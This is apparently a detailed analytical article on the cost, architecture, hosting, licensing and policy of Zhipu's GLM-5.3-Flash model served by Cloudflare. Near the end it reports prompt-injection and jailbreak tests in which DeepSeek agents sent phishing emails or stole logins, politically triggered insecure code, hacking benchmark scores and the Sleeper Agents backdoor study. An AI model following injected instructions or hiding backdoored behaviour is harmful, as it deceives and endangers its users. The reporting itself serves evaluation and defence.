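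Whether the wait matters depends on what else the user could be doing. On the December figures, choosing Flash over GLM-5.3 saves $4.43 per task and adds about 16 minutes. Sitting and waiting for Flash is therefore like earning $16 an hour, which is less than most programmers are paid. A job that runs overnight, or alongside nineteen others, doesn't keep anyone waiting, so lost time doesn't offset the saving.

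## Why the model is cheap to serve

GLM-5.3-Flash does less than half as much arithmetic per token as GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, and it needs about an eighth as much memory for each conversation. These savings could explain the price cut for cached input and perhaps for output. They are too small to explain the ninefold cut for fresh input, so Zhipu probably accepted a lower margin there.

### What a host pays for

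A host's biggest expense is chips. The number of tokens a chip can process in an hour depends on how fast it calculates, how much data fits in its memory and how quickly that data can reach the processing units. Most of that data is the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results the model has computed for each conversation.

For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Flash has 18 billion active parameters, so it needs about 36 billion operations per token, plus some for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

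Prefill is usually limited by calculation speed, because the chip can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens. In decode (writing the answer), the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, the processing units can work through data nearly 600 times faster than memory can deliver it, according to *Unweight*, a Cloudflare blog post by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch.

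Hosts reduce this waste by generating answers for many customers at once, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Krasnov and Galicer call this batching in *How we built the most efficient inference engine for Cloudflare's network*. The set-up guide for Flash from vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, shows the effect. On four Nvidia GB300 GPUs, a single request gets a token every 5.15 milliseconds. When 64 requests run together, each gets one every 13.92 milliseconds. Each customer waits 2.7 times as long per token, but the GPUs produce almost 24 times as many tokens in the same time.

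Batching helps less with the KV cache, because each conversation needs its own. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that with long-context models, the cache rather than the weights usually fills GPU memory first. Once memory is full, the host cannot add another request to the batch. A smaller cache therefore lets the host serve more customers on the same hardware.

### 18 billion parameters out of 320 billion

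Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in blocks called experts. In each layer, a small router scores 288 experts for the current token and selects the top 8. GLM-5.3, which has 40 billion active parameters, needs 2.2 times as much arithmetic involving the weights for each token.

The saving does not extend to memory space, because the host has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token uses it. Large batches also reduce the saving in memory traffic. If 64 requests each pick 8 of 288 experts at random, together they use about 84% of the experts in a layer, and the chip has to fetch all of those. For a busy host, the total number of parameters therefore matters nearly as much as the active number. Flash is smaller by this measure too, with less than half of GLM-5.3's total.

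Flash also has fewer layers than GLM-5.3, 45 compared with 78. *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a profile by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, takes the figure of 78 from the published configuration of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. A token has to pass through the layers in order, and when a model is spread over several chips, the chips usually have to exchange results at every layer, so a model with fewer layers needs fewer exchanges.

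Zhipu compares Flash with its older GLM-4.5, which is about the same size, at 355 billion parameters, but has 32 billion active parameters and 92 layers. Flash performs much better while using little more than half as many parameters per token. In its documentation, Zhipu credits the architecture and a new 30-trillion-token training dataset.

The standard version of Flash stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights need and leaves more room for conversations, which are held in the KV cache. According to vLLM's guide, four AMD MI355X GPUs have room for 14.9 million tokens of KV cache with the 8-bit version and 8.9 million with the 16-bit version. But this does little to explain why Flash is cheaper than GLM-5.2, since Cloudflare already ran GLM-5.2 with weights of 8 bits or fewer.

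Flash has an extra layer that drafts the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. This saves a lot of time on predictable text, such as the fixed format of a tool call. GLM-5.2 has a similar layer.

### A smaller memory for long texts

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. For each earlier token, it stores a key, which it uses for the comparison, and a value, which holds the content. These stored keys and values are called the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text in tokens, *L*, and the total number of comparisons grows with *L*².

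Flash replaces this in 34 of its 45 layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead of a list. In its simplest form, the summary is a grid of numbers *S*, and each new token adds its key *k* and value *v* to it:

*Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ*

To look something up, the layer multiplies the grid by the current token's query *q*. The grid is the same size after a million tokens as after a thousand, so the work per token stays the same too. Flash uses a version of this layer called Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot's Kimi models, which also lets old material fade and replaces outdated entries instead of adding new ones on top of them.

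A fixed-size summary cannot hold everything. If a coding agent needs the exact name of a variable it saw 400,000 tokens ago, the summary may no longer contain it.

The other 11 layers use sparse attention, which keeps an entry for every token but uses only a few of them at a time. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. In GLM-5.2, the indexer selects 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of a full million-token context. DeepSeek developed the method, and Zhipu adopted it with GLM-5. That model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes it as a way to reduce the cost of training and running the model.

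Sparse attention reduces arithmetic but saves little storage, because any earlier token might score highly at the next step and so has to be kept. SemiAnalysis explains that if the main attention selects *k* tokens at each step, its total work over a sequence of *L* tokens falls from *L*² to *L* × *k*. The indexer's work still grows with *L*², because it has to score every earlier token at each step.

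GLM-5.2 deals with this by running the indexer in only about one layer in four and reusing its selection in the next three. Flash instead shortens the indexer's list with a technique that Zhipu calls IndexPool. It merges every four index vectors into one weighted average, so at a million tokens the indexer scores about 262,000 entries rather than 1,048,576. This loses some precision, because four neighbouring tokens share one entry.

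Zhipu describes Flash as the first open frontier model to combine linear and sparse attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* dates an experimental Qwen model with a similar combination to 26 August, the same day as Flash. Moonshot followed in November by adding sparse attention to a new version of Kimi K3. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.4, instead uses sparse attention in all 78 layers, and Raschka estimates that its cache is as large as GLM-5.2's.

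### The cache in numbers

Zhipu reports that Flash needs 4.44 times less KV cache per layer than GLM-5.3, averaged over all its layers. Flash also has 45 layers to GLM-5.3's 78, so its whole cache is about 7.7 times smaller (4.44 × 78 ÷ 45).

Raschka arrives at nearly the same answer from the models' designs. At 16-bit precision, GLM-5.2 needs 93 KiB of cache for each token of text and Flash needs 11.7 KiB, a ratio of 8.0. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes.)

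Both figures are easy to reconstruct. Each GLM-5.2 layer stores 576 numbers per token at two bytes each, or 87.75 KiB over 78 layers, and the index vectors add about 5 KiB. In Flash, only the 11 sparse layers have a cache that grows with the text. They appear to store 512 numbers per token each, or 11 KiB in total, plus 0.7 KiB for the merged index vectors. The linear layers add a fixed amount per conversation, which adds little per token in a long one.

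One conversation that fills the million-token window therefore takes up 93 GiB of memory on GLM-5.2, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold, and just under 12 GiB on Flash. At the end of the 40-call coding job, when the prompt is 166,000 tokens long, it takes up 14.7 GiB on GLM-5.2 and 1.9 GiB on Flash.

Zhipu concedes that two rival models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, have slightly smaller caches per layer. Since a host has to store the cache for every layer, the total matters more:

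| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 93 KiB | 93 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 27 KiB | 27 GiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45 | 11.7 KiB | 11.7 GiB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 6.7 KiB | 6.7 GiB |

In Raschka's figures, only DeepSeek has a smaller cache than Flash. Kimi K3's cache is more than twice the size of Flash's because Kimi K3 has more than twice as many layers. DeepSeek's small cache may be one reason its cached input costs less than half as much as Flash's on Cloudflare.

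### How much of the price cut this explains

The price of fresh input is the easiest to check, because arithmetic is the main cost of prefill. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 does 3.0 times as much attention arithmetic as Flash per layer and per head (heads are the parallel units that compute a layer's attention). If the two models have the same number of heads, GLM-5.3 does 5.2 times as much over all the layers.

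The effect on the total depends on the length of the text. In GLM-5.3, working with the 2,048 selected tokens takes roughly 22 billion operations per new token, based on the settings that SemiAnalysis lists. The indexer adds about 17 billion when the text is 100,000 tokens long and 180 billion when it is a million. Adding the arithmetic for the weights gives these rough totals:

| Length of the text so far | GLM-5.3, billion operations per token | Flash, billion operations per token | Ratio |
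|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 80 | 36 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 tokens | 119 | 44 | 2.7 |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 282 | 75 | 3.8 |

Most prompts are far shorter than a million tokens, so the typical saving on fresh input is probably twofold to threefold, compared with a 9.3-fold drop in price.

For output, the saving depends on what limits the batch. If the limit is arithmetic or fetching the weights, Flash costs a little less than half as much to serve. If the limit is space for the cache, about eight times as many conversations fit in the same memory, and perhaps more, because Flash's weights also take up less room. For cached input, the host mainly pays to store and move the cache, so Flash could plausibly cost about an eighth as much.

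The next table shows what Flash would cost if Zhipu had lowered GLM-5.3's prices only in line with these savings.

| Per million tokens | GLM-5.3's price | Estimated saving | Price with only that saving | Flash's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.40 | 2.2 to 3.8 times | $0.37 to $0.64 | $0.15 |
| Cached input | $0.26 | about 8 times | about $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Output | $4.40 | 2.2 to 8 times or more | $2.00 to $0.55 or less | $0.50 |

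Fresh input is priced at no more than half of what the design alone would explain. The rest of the reduction could come from better serving software, cheaper chips or a smaller margin. This is an inference, but the exact one-tenth ratio in the yuan prices supports it, because it looks more like a target than the result of a cost calculation.

GLM-5.3's prices also appear to have left plenty of room for a cut. SemiAnalysis runs GLM-5.3 on different chips with a workload that imitates coding agents, and estimates the hardware cost per million tokens, counting input and output together. Its *GLM 5.3 744B* gives an early December cost of $0.012 on Nvidia's GB300. Its *Running GLM-5.3 on MI355X* gives $0.023 on AMD's MI355X, at a slower speed for each user.

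The 40-call coding job costs about $0.36 per million tokens at GLM-5.3's list prices, which is 16 to 30 times the cost of that hardware, and $0.041 at Flash's prices. If the two workloads are similar, a host could sell the larger GLM-5.3 at Flash's prices and still cover its hardware costs.

Few hosts could do that. The estimates assume the low hardware costs of the largest cloud companies and GPUs that stay busy, and they leave out staff, free usage and the cost of developing the model. They also use December's software, which is probably faster than what hosts had in August. Still, the gap is so wide that a large part of GLM-5.3's price must cover something other than chips.

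LatePost describes running models as a high-margin business if one ignores the cost of computing power and research. Those are the two largest costs, so the remark is weak evidence about whether Zhipu makes money on Flash.

### Zhipu's system on Chinese chips

Zhipu runs Flash on Chinese-made chips, which it says are short of memory and bandwidth. Flash's small cache therefore helps Zhipu more than it helps a host with top-end Nvidia GPUs.

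Zhipu built the serving engine on SGLang, another open-source serving program. The engine divides the work among three groups of chips. One converts images and video into a form the model can use, one does prefill and one does decode. Zhipu can enlarge each group separately, for example by adding prefill chips when customers send long prompts. The separation also keeps long prompts from delaying answers already under way.

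The engine stores weights and does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and its cache mixes 8-bit and 16-bit formats. It also does some extra calculation to avoid moving data, which is worthwhile on chips with limited bandwidth. An agent running GLM-5.3 helped the engineers write and tune the low-level code, according to Zhipu's documentation.

Zhipu reports that all this made the system three times as fast as its first version on the same hardware, with a cost per token "comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". The threefold gain is a large improvement, but first versions are often slow. The comparison with Nvidia is hard to assess. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Zhipu has not named the chips or published their speed or power use. Zhipu also has not said which Nvidia GPUs it means.

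The cost of running the same model varies greatly between chips, and the gap depends on how fast each user gets tokens. With GLM-5.3, Nvidia's GPUs are up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's at 150 tokens per second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. At 50 tokens per second, the difference is much smaller. SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $0.018 on Nvidia's B300 and $0.023 for AMD.

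LatePost reported that the suppliers might be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Zhipu did not comment. vLLM's guide includes a tested set-up for running the model on 32 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, half for prefill and half for decode, but this does not show what Zhipu itself uses.

The number of chips is also unclear. Zhipu's English documentation mentions "tens of thousands". In *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量*, a short report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that the company confirmed 100,000. LatePost reported more than 100,000.

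The claim about cost would be harder to believe if there were 100,000 chips rather than 30,000. During the free test as Ox Alpha, Flash handled about 10 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,200 per second for each of 100,000 chips, though many of them may have been idle. Even at the advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, each chip would process only about 11,600 per second. SemiAnalysis measured 18,266 per second on one AMD MI355X running GLM-5.3, which has more than twice as many active parameters. Unless the workloads were very different, the Chinese chips would have to be much cheaper than AMD's to match their cost per token. With 30,000 chips, the same capacity would require about 38,600 tokens per second from each, which would be far more impressive.

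Some coverage confused the capacity with the traffic. 龙, in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验*, quotes SemiAnalysis on 100 trillion free tokens a day running on Chinese chips.

### Cloudflare's system on GPUs

Cloudflare runs its models on GPUs in its own data centers. Its engineering posts cover Kimi, GLM-5.2 and some smaller models but not Flash, so the gains below show what its system can do but don't establish the cost of running Flash.

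| Change | Tested on | Gain | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Kimi K2.5 | Slow-case time per token fell from about 100 ms to 20–30 ms | Needs a more complex load balancer |
| Session header for heavy internal users | Kimi K2.5 | Cached share of input at peak times rose from 60% to 80% | Customers' software has to send it |
| 8-bit KV cache | Kimi K2.6 | 41% higher peak output, about 30% lower cost per token | 4–9% slower at the same number of requests |
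| 4-bit weights | GLM-5.2 | Decode 16–55% faster | Prefill 15% slower |
| Lossless weight compression | Llama 3.1 8B | Model 13–22% smaller | 30–40% lower throughput |

The first two rows come from *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov. Cloudflare got the faster decoding with the same number of GPUs, even though traffic was growing. The higher cached share matters just as much because it halved the share of input that needs prefill, from 40% to 20%. Cloudflare can also move stored results from GPU memory to ordinary solid-state drives, so they stay available longer and more requests can reuse them.

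The 8-bit cache lowers the cost of serving the model because it uses less memory, which leaves room for more simultaneous requests. Cloudflare's test system handled 64 requests at once with the 8-bit cache, but ran out of memory somewhere above 32 with the 16-bit cache. The 8-bit cache makes each request slightly slower, because the GPU has to convert the numbers as it uses them, but the additional requests more than made up for the lost speed.

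Using 4-bit weights reduced GLM-5.2 from 705 GB to 421 GB. This made decode faster because there was less data to fetch, but it slowed prefill because the GPU has to expand the weights before calculating with them. Since Cloudflare runs the two stages on separate machines, it can use 4-bit weights for decode and 8-bit weights for prefill.

Cloudflare calls the effect on quality indistinguishable. GLM-5.2's scores changed by no more than about 0.8 points on any test, and Kimi's scores fell by at most one point with an 8-bit cache. Most of these tests use short questions, though, so they might miss errors that build up over a long coding session.

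Lossless compression avoids that risk because it restores the weights exactly. It gives shorter codes to the most common patterns in the weights. InfoQ (2026) reported that it helps models run faster, but in Cloudflare's own tests they ran slower because unpacking the weights took more time than the smaller size saved. For now, its main benefit is that more models fit on a GPU. The method targets 16-bit weights, though, and Flash normally comes in 8 bits.

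Packing hundreds of conversations into one GPU also creates a risk that a bookkeeping error could give one customer data from another's conversation. Cloudflare therefore labels each block of cache memory and checks the label before using the block. If the label does not match, the system cancels the request. In tests on a mid-sized model, the checks reduced throughput by less than 1%. Cloudflare turns them on separately for each deployment, so they may not have covered Flash.

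Cloudflare has also changed its serving software, introducing its own engine, Infire, in 2025. In Cloudflare's tests, Infire was up to 7% faster than vLLM on an otherwise idle machine. It handled 86% more requests per second than vLLM in conditions closer to Cloudflare's real network, where vLLM had to run inside a security layer with limited processor time. In spring 2026, Chen and colleagues described running Kimi K2.5 with Infire on eight H100 GPUs, with room left for the cache.

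But in a later post on Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, Cloudflare says it runs its experiments and production traffic on SGLang, which it found to be the fastest option available. Flash arrived after GLM-5.2, so Cloudflare probably ran it on SGLang too. In that case, Cloudflare and Zhipu built on the same free software, and every other host can use many of the improvements that either company contributes.

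Some of Cloudflare's gains would be smaller with Flash. Flash's cache is already so small that halving it frees much less memory per conversation than with Kimi. vLLM cannot use an 8-bit cache with Flash on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, though SGLang may differ. A 4-bit version of Flash exists, but vLLM's guide lists it only for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

A new way of running the experts in vLLM later increased Flash's output tokens per second by 22–44% on eight H200s, the type of GPU in Cloudflare's Kimi K2.6 tests. For a host with enough customers to use the extra capacity, this lowers the cost of each output token by 18–31%, and the host keeps the savings as long as the list price stays the same.

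## What changes when a US company hosts the model

When Cloudflare hosts GLM-5.3-Flash, customers' prompts and payments go to Cloudflare instead of Zhipu. The licence lets Cloudflare host the model without paying Zhipu, and US export restrictions on Zhipu do not seem to prevent it. But Cloudflare runs the model that Zhipu trained, so customers still get any political slant or security weakness in the weights.

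Cloudflare planned to withdraw Flash on 20 November. Most of this also applies to GLM-5.3, which Cloudflare hosts in the same way and planned to keep.

### Where a request goes

Cloudflare's page for Flash labels the model "Cloudflare-hosted", which means that the weights run on Cloudflare's own machines. A reseller would instead pass each request on to Zhipu's API, so Zhipu would receive the customer's text, though the model name and price might be the same.

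If a programmer in Ohio asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program, the agent sends its instructions and the code to Cloudflare, which runs the model and returns the answer. Zhipu, which trained the model, takes no part and does not learn of the request. The weights have no connection of their own back to Zhipu.

If the programmer uses Zhipu's API, the code goes to Jingsheng Hengxing Technology, the Singapore company that operates the service. If the programmer uses a reseller, the code goes to both the reseller and the Singapore company. Cloudflare also acts as an intermediary when a customer uses AI Gateway to reach another provider, and Cloudflare's *Data usage* warns that these providers may keep the text under their own terms.

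| | Cloudflare hosts the model | Zhipu's API | Zhipu's API through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Cloudflare | Zhipu | Zhipu |
| Who receives the text | Cloudflare | Zhipu's Singapore company and its contractors | The reseller, then Zhipu's company and its contractors |
| Main contract | Cloudflare's subscription agreement | Zhipu's terms, under Singapore law | The reseller's terms |
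| Who gets the money | Cloudflare | Zhipu | The reseller, which pays Zhipu |

Text sent to an American host may be processed outside the United States. Cloudflare says its GPUs are in data centers "close to your users", so a request from Frankfurt might run in Europe. The US government might still be able to obtain the data, because a 2018 law called the CLOUD Act lets it demand data that an American provider controls abroad. A European customer who moves from Zhipu to Cloudflare still depends on a foreign company and its government.

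### What the MIT licence allows

Flash has an unmodified MIT licence, according to IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Zro's *Model licenses*, a small host's list of the terms for its models, lists GLM-5.2 as MIT-licensed too. The licence is free and lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. This condition hardly affects a host, because it sends its customers the model's answers, not the weights.

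Cloudflare therefore owes Zhipu no royalty and can keep the whole 14.6 cents when a customer runs the 40-call coding job. Its page for Flash links to the licence and mentions no agreement with Zhipu. The payment terms of any private agreement are not public. Cloudflare seems to have listed the model on release day, so Zhipu may have helped it prepare, but such help would not require Cloudflare to pay Zhipu.

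Zhipu also cannot recall the model. The licence has no end date, and the Hugging Face page for Flash showed 441,348 downloads by 2 September, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an article by the Italian IT company noze. Zhipu can choose stricter terms for its next model, but people who already have Flash can keep using it under the MIT licence.

The licence also allows more than Zhipu's API terms do. Zhipu's *Terms of use* (2026) forbid API customers from using the model to make decisions about credit, employment or housing, or to train competing models. US customers may not send it health records covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA. These limits don't apply to the downloaded weights. A clinic that wants to summarize patient records could run its own copy or look for a host that will sign the contract HIPAA requires. It would still have to follow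 the law and the host's rules.

Users have little protection when something goes wrong. The MIT licence provides the model "as is", with no warranty. Cloudflare says that it neither creates nor trains the models, and that each model's licence terms apply between the customer and the developer. If Flash deletes a customer's database, the customer is unlikely to get much compensation from Zhipu.

Zhipu's API customers are not much better off. Zhipu's terms cap the company's liability at $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous six months, whichever is greater. At 14.6 cents a job, a customer would have to run about 685 coding jobs in six months to spend $100.

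### The stricter licence on GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 comes with its own "GLM-5.3 License". noze, which read the text in September, found that it follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds a condition for very large hosts.

The condition applies to companies that sell access to models and give customers real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

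Two uses are exempt from review, whatever the company's revenue: building GLM-5.3 into a particular feature of a product for end users, and relaying requests to a model that somebody else hosts.

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | GLM-5.3 License |
| Fee to Zhipu | None | None mentioned by noze |
| Hosts with revenue up to $10 billion | No review | No review |
| Larger hosts | No review | Must pass Zhipu's security review |

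Cloudflare is well below the threshold, with revenue of about $1.7 billion in 2024. The review would apply to cloud companies the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They could host Flash without asking Zhipu, but would need its approval to sell direct access to GLM-5.3.

That approval might be difficult to get. A useful security review could require the host to describe how it protects its systems, and some of that information might fall under US export controls. Sending it to Zhipu could then require a government licence.

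noze notes that the condition keeps GLM-5.3 outside the usual definition of open source, because one use depends on the developer's permission. For a smaller company, the licence works much like MIT.

### What happens to customers' text

Under its current terms, "Cloudflare does not use Customer Content processed by Workers AI to train AI models." Customer Content includes prompts and replies. Cloudflare also promises "zero data retention", which means that for an ordinary request it keeps neither after delivering the reply.

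Cloudflare may still store text when a customer turns on logging in AI Gateway, saves results in a Cloudflare database or sends requests to a queue. People who pay with AI Gateway credits therefore have reason to check their logging settings. Cloudflare may also keep text to meet legal obligations, and it keeps records such as times, token counts and the model used.

Cloudflare does not explain how the promise fits with prompt caching, which requires keeping stored results after the reply is sent. These results contain information about the text, though not the text itself. Customers with very sensitive material should ask Cloudflare how long it keeps the cached results.

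The promise may also be newer than the model. A version of the terms dated 24 August, *Data usage* (2026), does not mention zero retention. It rules out training "any AI models made available on Workers AI", which is narrower than the current wording, though it also rules out using the text to improve any services without consent. On the forum Hacker News, one user pointed out that OpenRouter listed Cloudflare as keeping prompts for an unknown period, while another insisted that zero retention was available with Cloudflare's unified billing. Since the August version predates Flash by only two days, early customers probably had the weaker written promise.

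Zhipu's written API terms are similar. Zhipu promises not to use API customers' text to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. One copy of this promise is still in square brackets, which may be left over from a draft. An addendum to its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that Zhipu processes the text in real time and does not save it on its servers.

These promises cover businesses and developers who use the API. Individual users of Zhipu's other services get much less protection, because the terms give Zhipu a permanent licence to their text and let it use that text to improve its products.

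It is less certain where the text goes. Zhipu's privacy policy says the company "generally" processes data in Singapore, but the policy dates from September 2025, almost a year before Flash. If the Chinese-made chips that run Flash are also in China, at least some prompts probably go there too.

The host's location matters because governments can demand data. Zhipu promises to tell API customers about legally binding requests from law enforcement, unless the law forbids it. Singapore law governs the contract, but Zhipu's parent company is in Beijing, and China's intelligence law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. When Cloudflare hosts the model, Zhipu never receives customers' text, so it would have none to hand over under a Chinese order. US authorities could still demand data from Cloudflare, but it can only hand over what it has kept.

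Customers cannot easily check either company's promises. Those who cannot accept that risk can run the model on their own hardware, because Zhipu published the weights.

### Whether the Entity List stands in the way

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The list names organizations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2025), the ten companies help modernize China's military through advanced AI research. The rule gives no examples or evidence.

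In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025), Zhipu strongly objected and said the decision had no factual basis. It also predicted that the listing would not materially affect its business, since it had all the core technology it needed to build large models.

A committee of officials from several departments decides which companies are on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so Zhipu is probably still on the list.

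The listing restricts what others can send to Zhipu. An exporter needs a licence to supply a listed company with anything covered by US export rules, and the government refuses by default. The licence requirement applies to advanced Nvidia chips, for example, and to many kinds of software and technical information. It also covers goods re-exported from other countries.

Cloudflare downloads the Flash files that Zhipu has already published and runs them on its own GPUs, without sending Zhipu anything. Zhipu's place on the US Entity List does not prohibit this, and US export rules generally exclude software that is freely available to the public. The Entity List is also not a financial sanctions list, so it does not by itself stop Americans from buying access to Zhipu's API.

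Cloudflare might need an export licence to cooperate more closely with Zhipu, for example if its engineers sent Zhipu unpublished code to make the model run faster. They would generally be allowed to publish the same improvement for everyone in SGLang.

A prompt can count as an export, for example when an American engineer pastes restricted chip designs into Zhipu's API and so sends them to a foreign company. Zhipu's terms forbid US customers to submit material covered by export controls. Zhipu, which is itself on the US Entity List, also requires every customer to confirm that they are not on it.

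### US limits on Chinese models

By early December 2026, American politicians had proposed limits on Chinese models, but there appeared to be no general federal ban on private companies using them. In July, Engadget's *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported, citing CNBC, that the government was unhappy with companies turning to these models to save money.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Even if DeepSeek were added, Cloudflare could probably keep hosting its published models, for the same reasons that apply to Zhipu's.

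In November, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules concern Chinese companies that rent American computing power, so they could make it harder for Zhipu to train or serve models on rented Nvidia chips. They do not target Americans who run Chinese models.

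Government users face tighter limits. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. In June 2025, members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions.

A ban on a Chinese company's app or website would not necessarily cover its model when hosted on an American server, but a ban on any model developed in China would.

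The most detailed recent case for action is a joint report dated 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). It finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Hosting in the US makes it harder to track. When an American app uses Flash through Cloudflare, no traffic goes to China, and the app's users may never learn which model is behind it.

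The report recommends building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, and sharing information about threats. It also calls for "durable rules" and penalties for illicitly copying the abilities of American models. One of its annexes covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber forces.

The committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Replacing that equipment later cost billions of dollars. Both products appeal to buyers because they are cheap and they work, but a hosted model is much easier to replace than a radio tower. A Cloudflare customer can often switch by changing the model's name in the program and testing the results. Switching is harder for a company that has retrained the model on its own data or built a large product around the way it behaves.

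Cloudflare's decision to withdraw Flash does not look like a response to this pressure. The company announced the withdrawal two weeks before the date on the House report and recommended another Zhipu model as a replacement.

### Problems that stay in the weights

A host can control who receives the text, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from its training. Flash could give a slanted answer about Taiwan or write insecure code whether it runs on Cloudflare's servers or Zhipu's.

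The best-known official tests are of DeepSeek's models, not Zhipu's. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole login details.

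CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

These are large differences, though CAISI is part of the department that put Zhipu on the Entity List. The results don't apply directly to Flash, which came out almost a year later and was trained differently. They are a good reason to run the same tests on Flash before giving it access to email or passwords.

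Political training may also affect code. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompts contained no politically sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It suspected an accidental side effect of training rather than deliberate sabotage. The 19% rate matters more to most users because it applies to ordinary work.

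Zhipu's newer models also raise the opposite concern, that they are too good at hacking. According to Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, cyber skills "developed faster than we expected" during training. The card includes results from ExploitGym, a test of 869 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 130 with the longer of two time limits, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. The card lists 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are for the larger model and don't show how well Flash would do.

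Cloudflare can block an account that uses a model for attacks, but it cannot stop an attacker from downloading the weights and running them elsewhere. Zhipu's security review does not solve this either, because it applies only to hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue.

### What open weights make possible

Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can inspect and change them. Inspecting an open model let CrowdStrike rule out the developer's server as the cause in its test. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and reported that the model's reasoning scores hardly changed. Outsiders can usually inspect or change a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

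Researchers cannot tell what a model will do by reading its 320 billion parameters. They have to test it, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The House committee likewise warns that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The experiment shows that such hidden behaviour is possible, but it is not evidence that Zhipu's models have it.

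Cloudflare's customers also benefit less from open weights than people who run their own copy. Cloudflare's page for Flash lists no way to retrain the model, so customers who want a modified version have to get it elsewhere.

Customers may not know which version of the model they are using. After Cloudflare described its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, one Hacker News user argued that selling a compressed model without saying so on its product page was fraud. If Cloudflare compressed Flash too, safety test results for the downloaded weights might not apply exactly to the hosted version.

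The safest approach is to test the model on the company's own kind of work, through the host that will run it. An agent that reads emails from strangers should not have permission to send money or change passwords. This restriction is sensible with an American model too, but CAISI's results suggest it may matter more with a Chinese one.

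## Competition among hosts of the same model

On 3 November 2026, OpenRouter listed 36 hosts for GLM-5.3-Flash. Sixteen, including Zhipu, charged Zhipu's list price, 18 charged less and two charged more. Competition has produced some large discounts, but many hosts have not matched them, partly because hosts of the same model differ in speed, reliability and sometimes accuracy.

### What theory predicts

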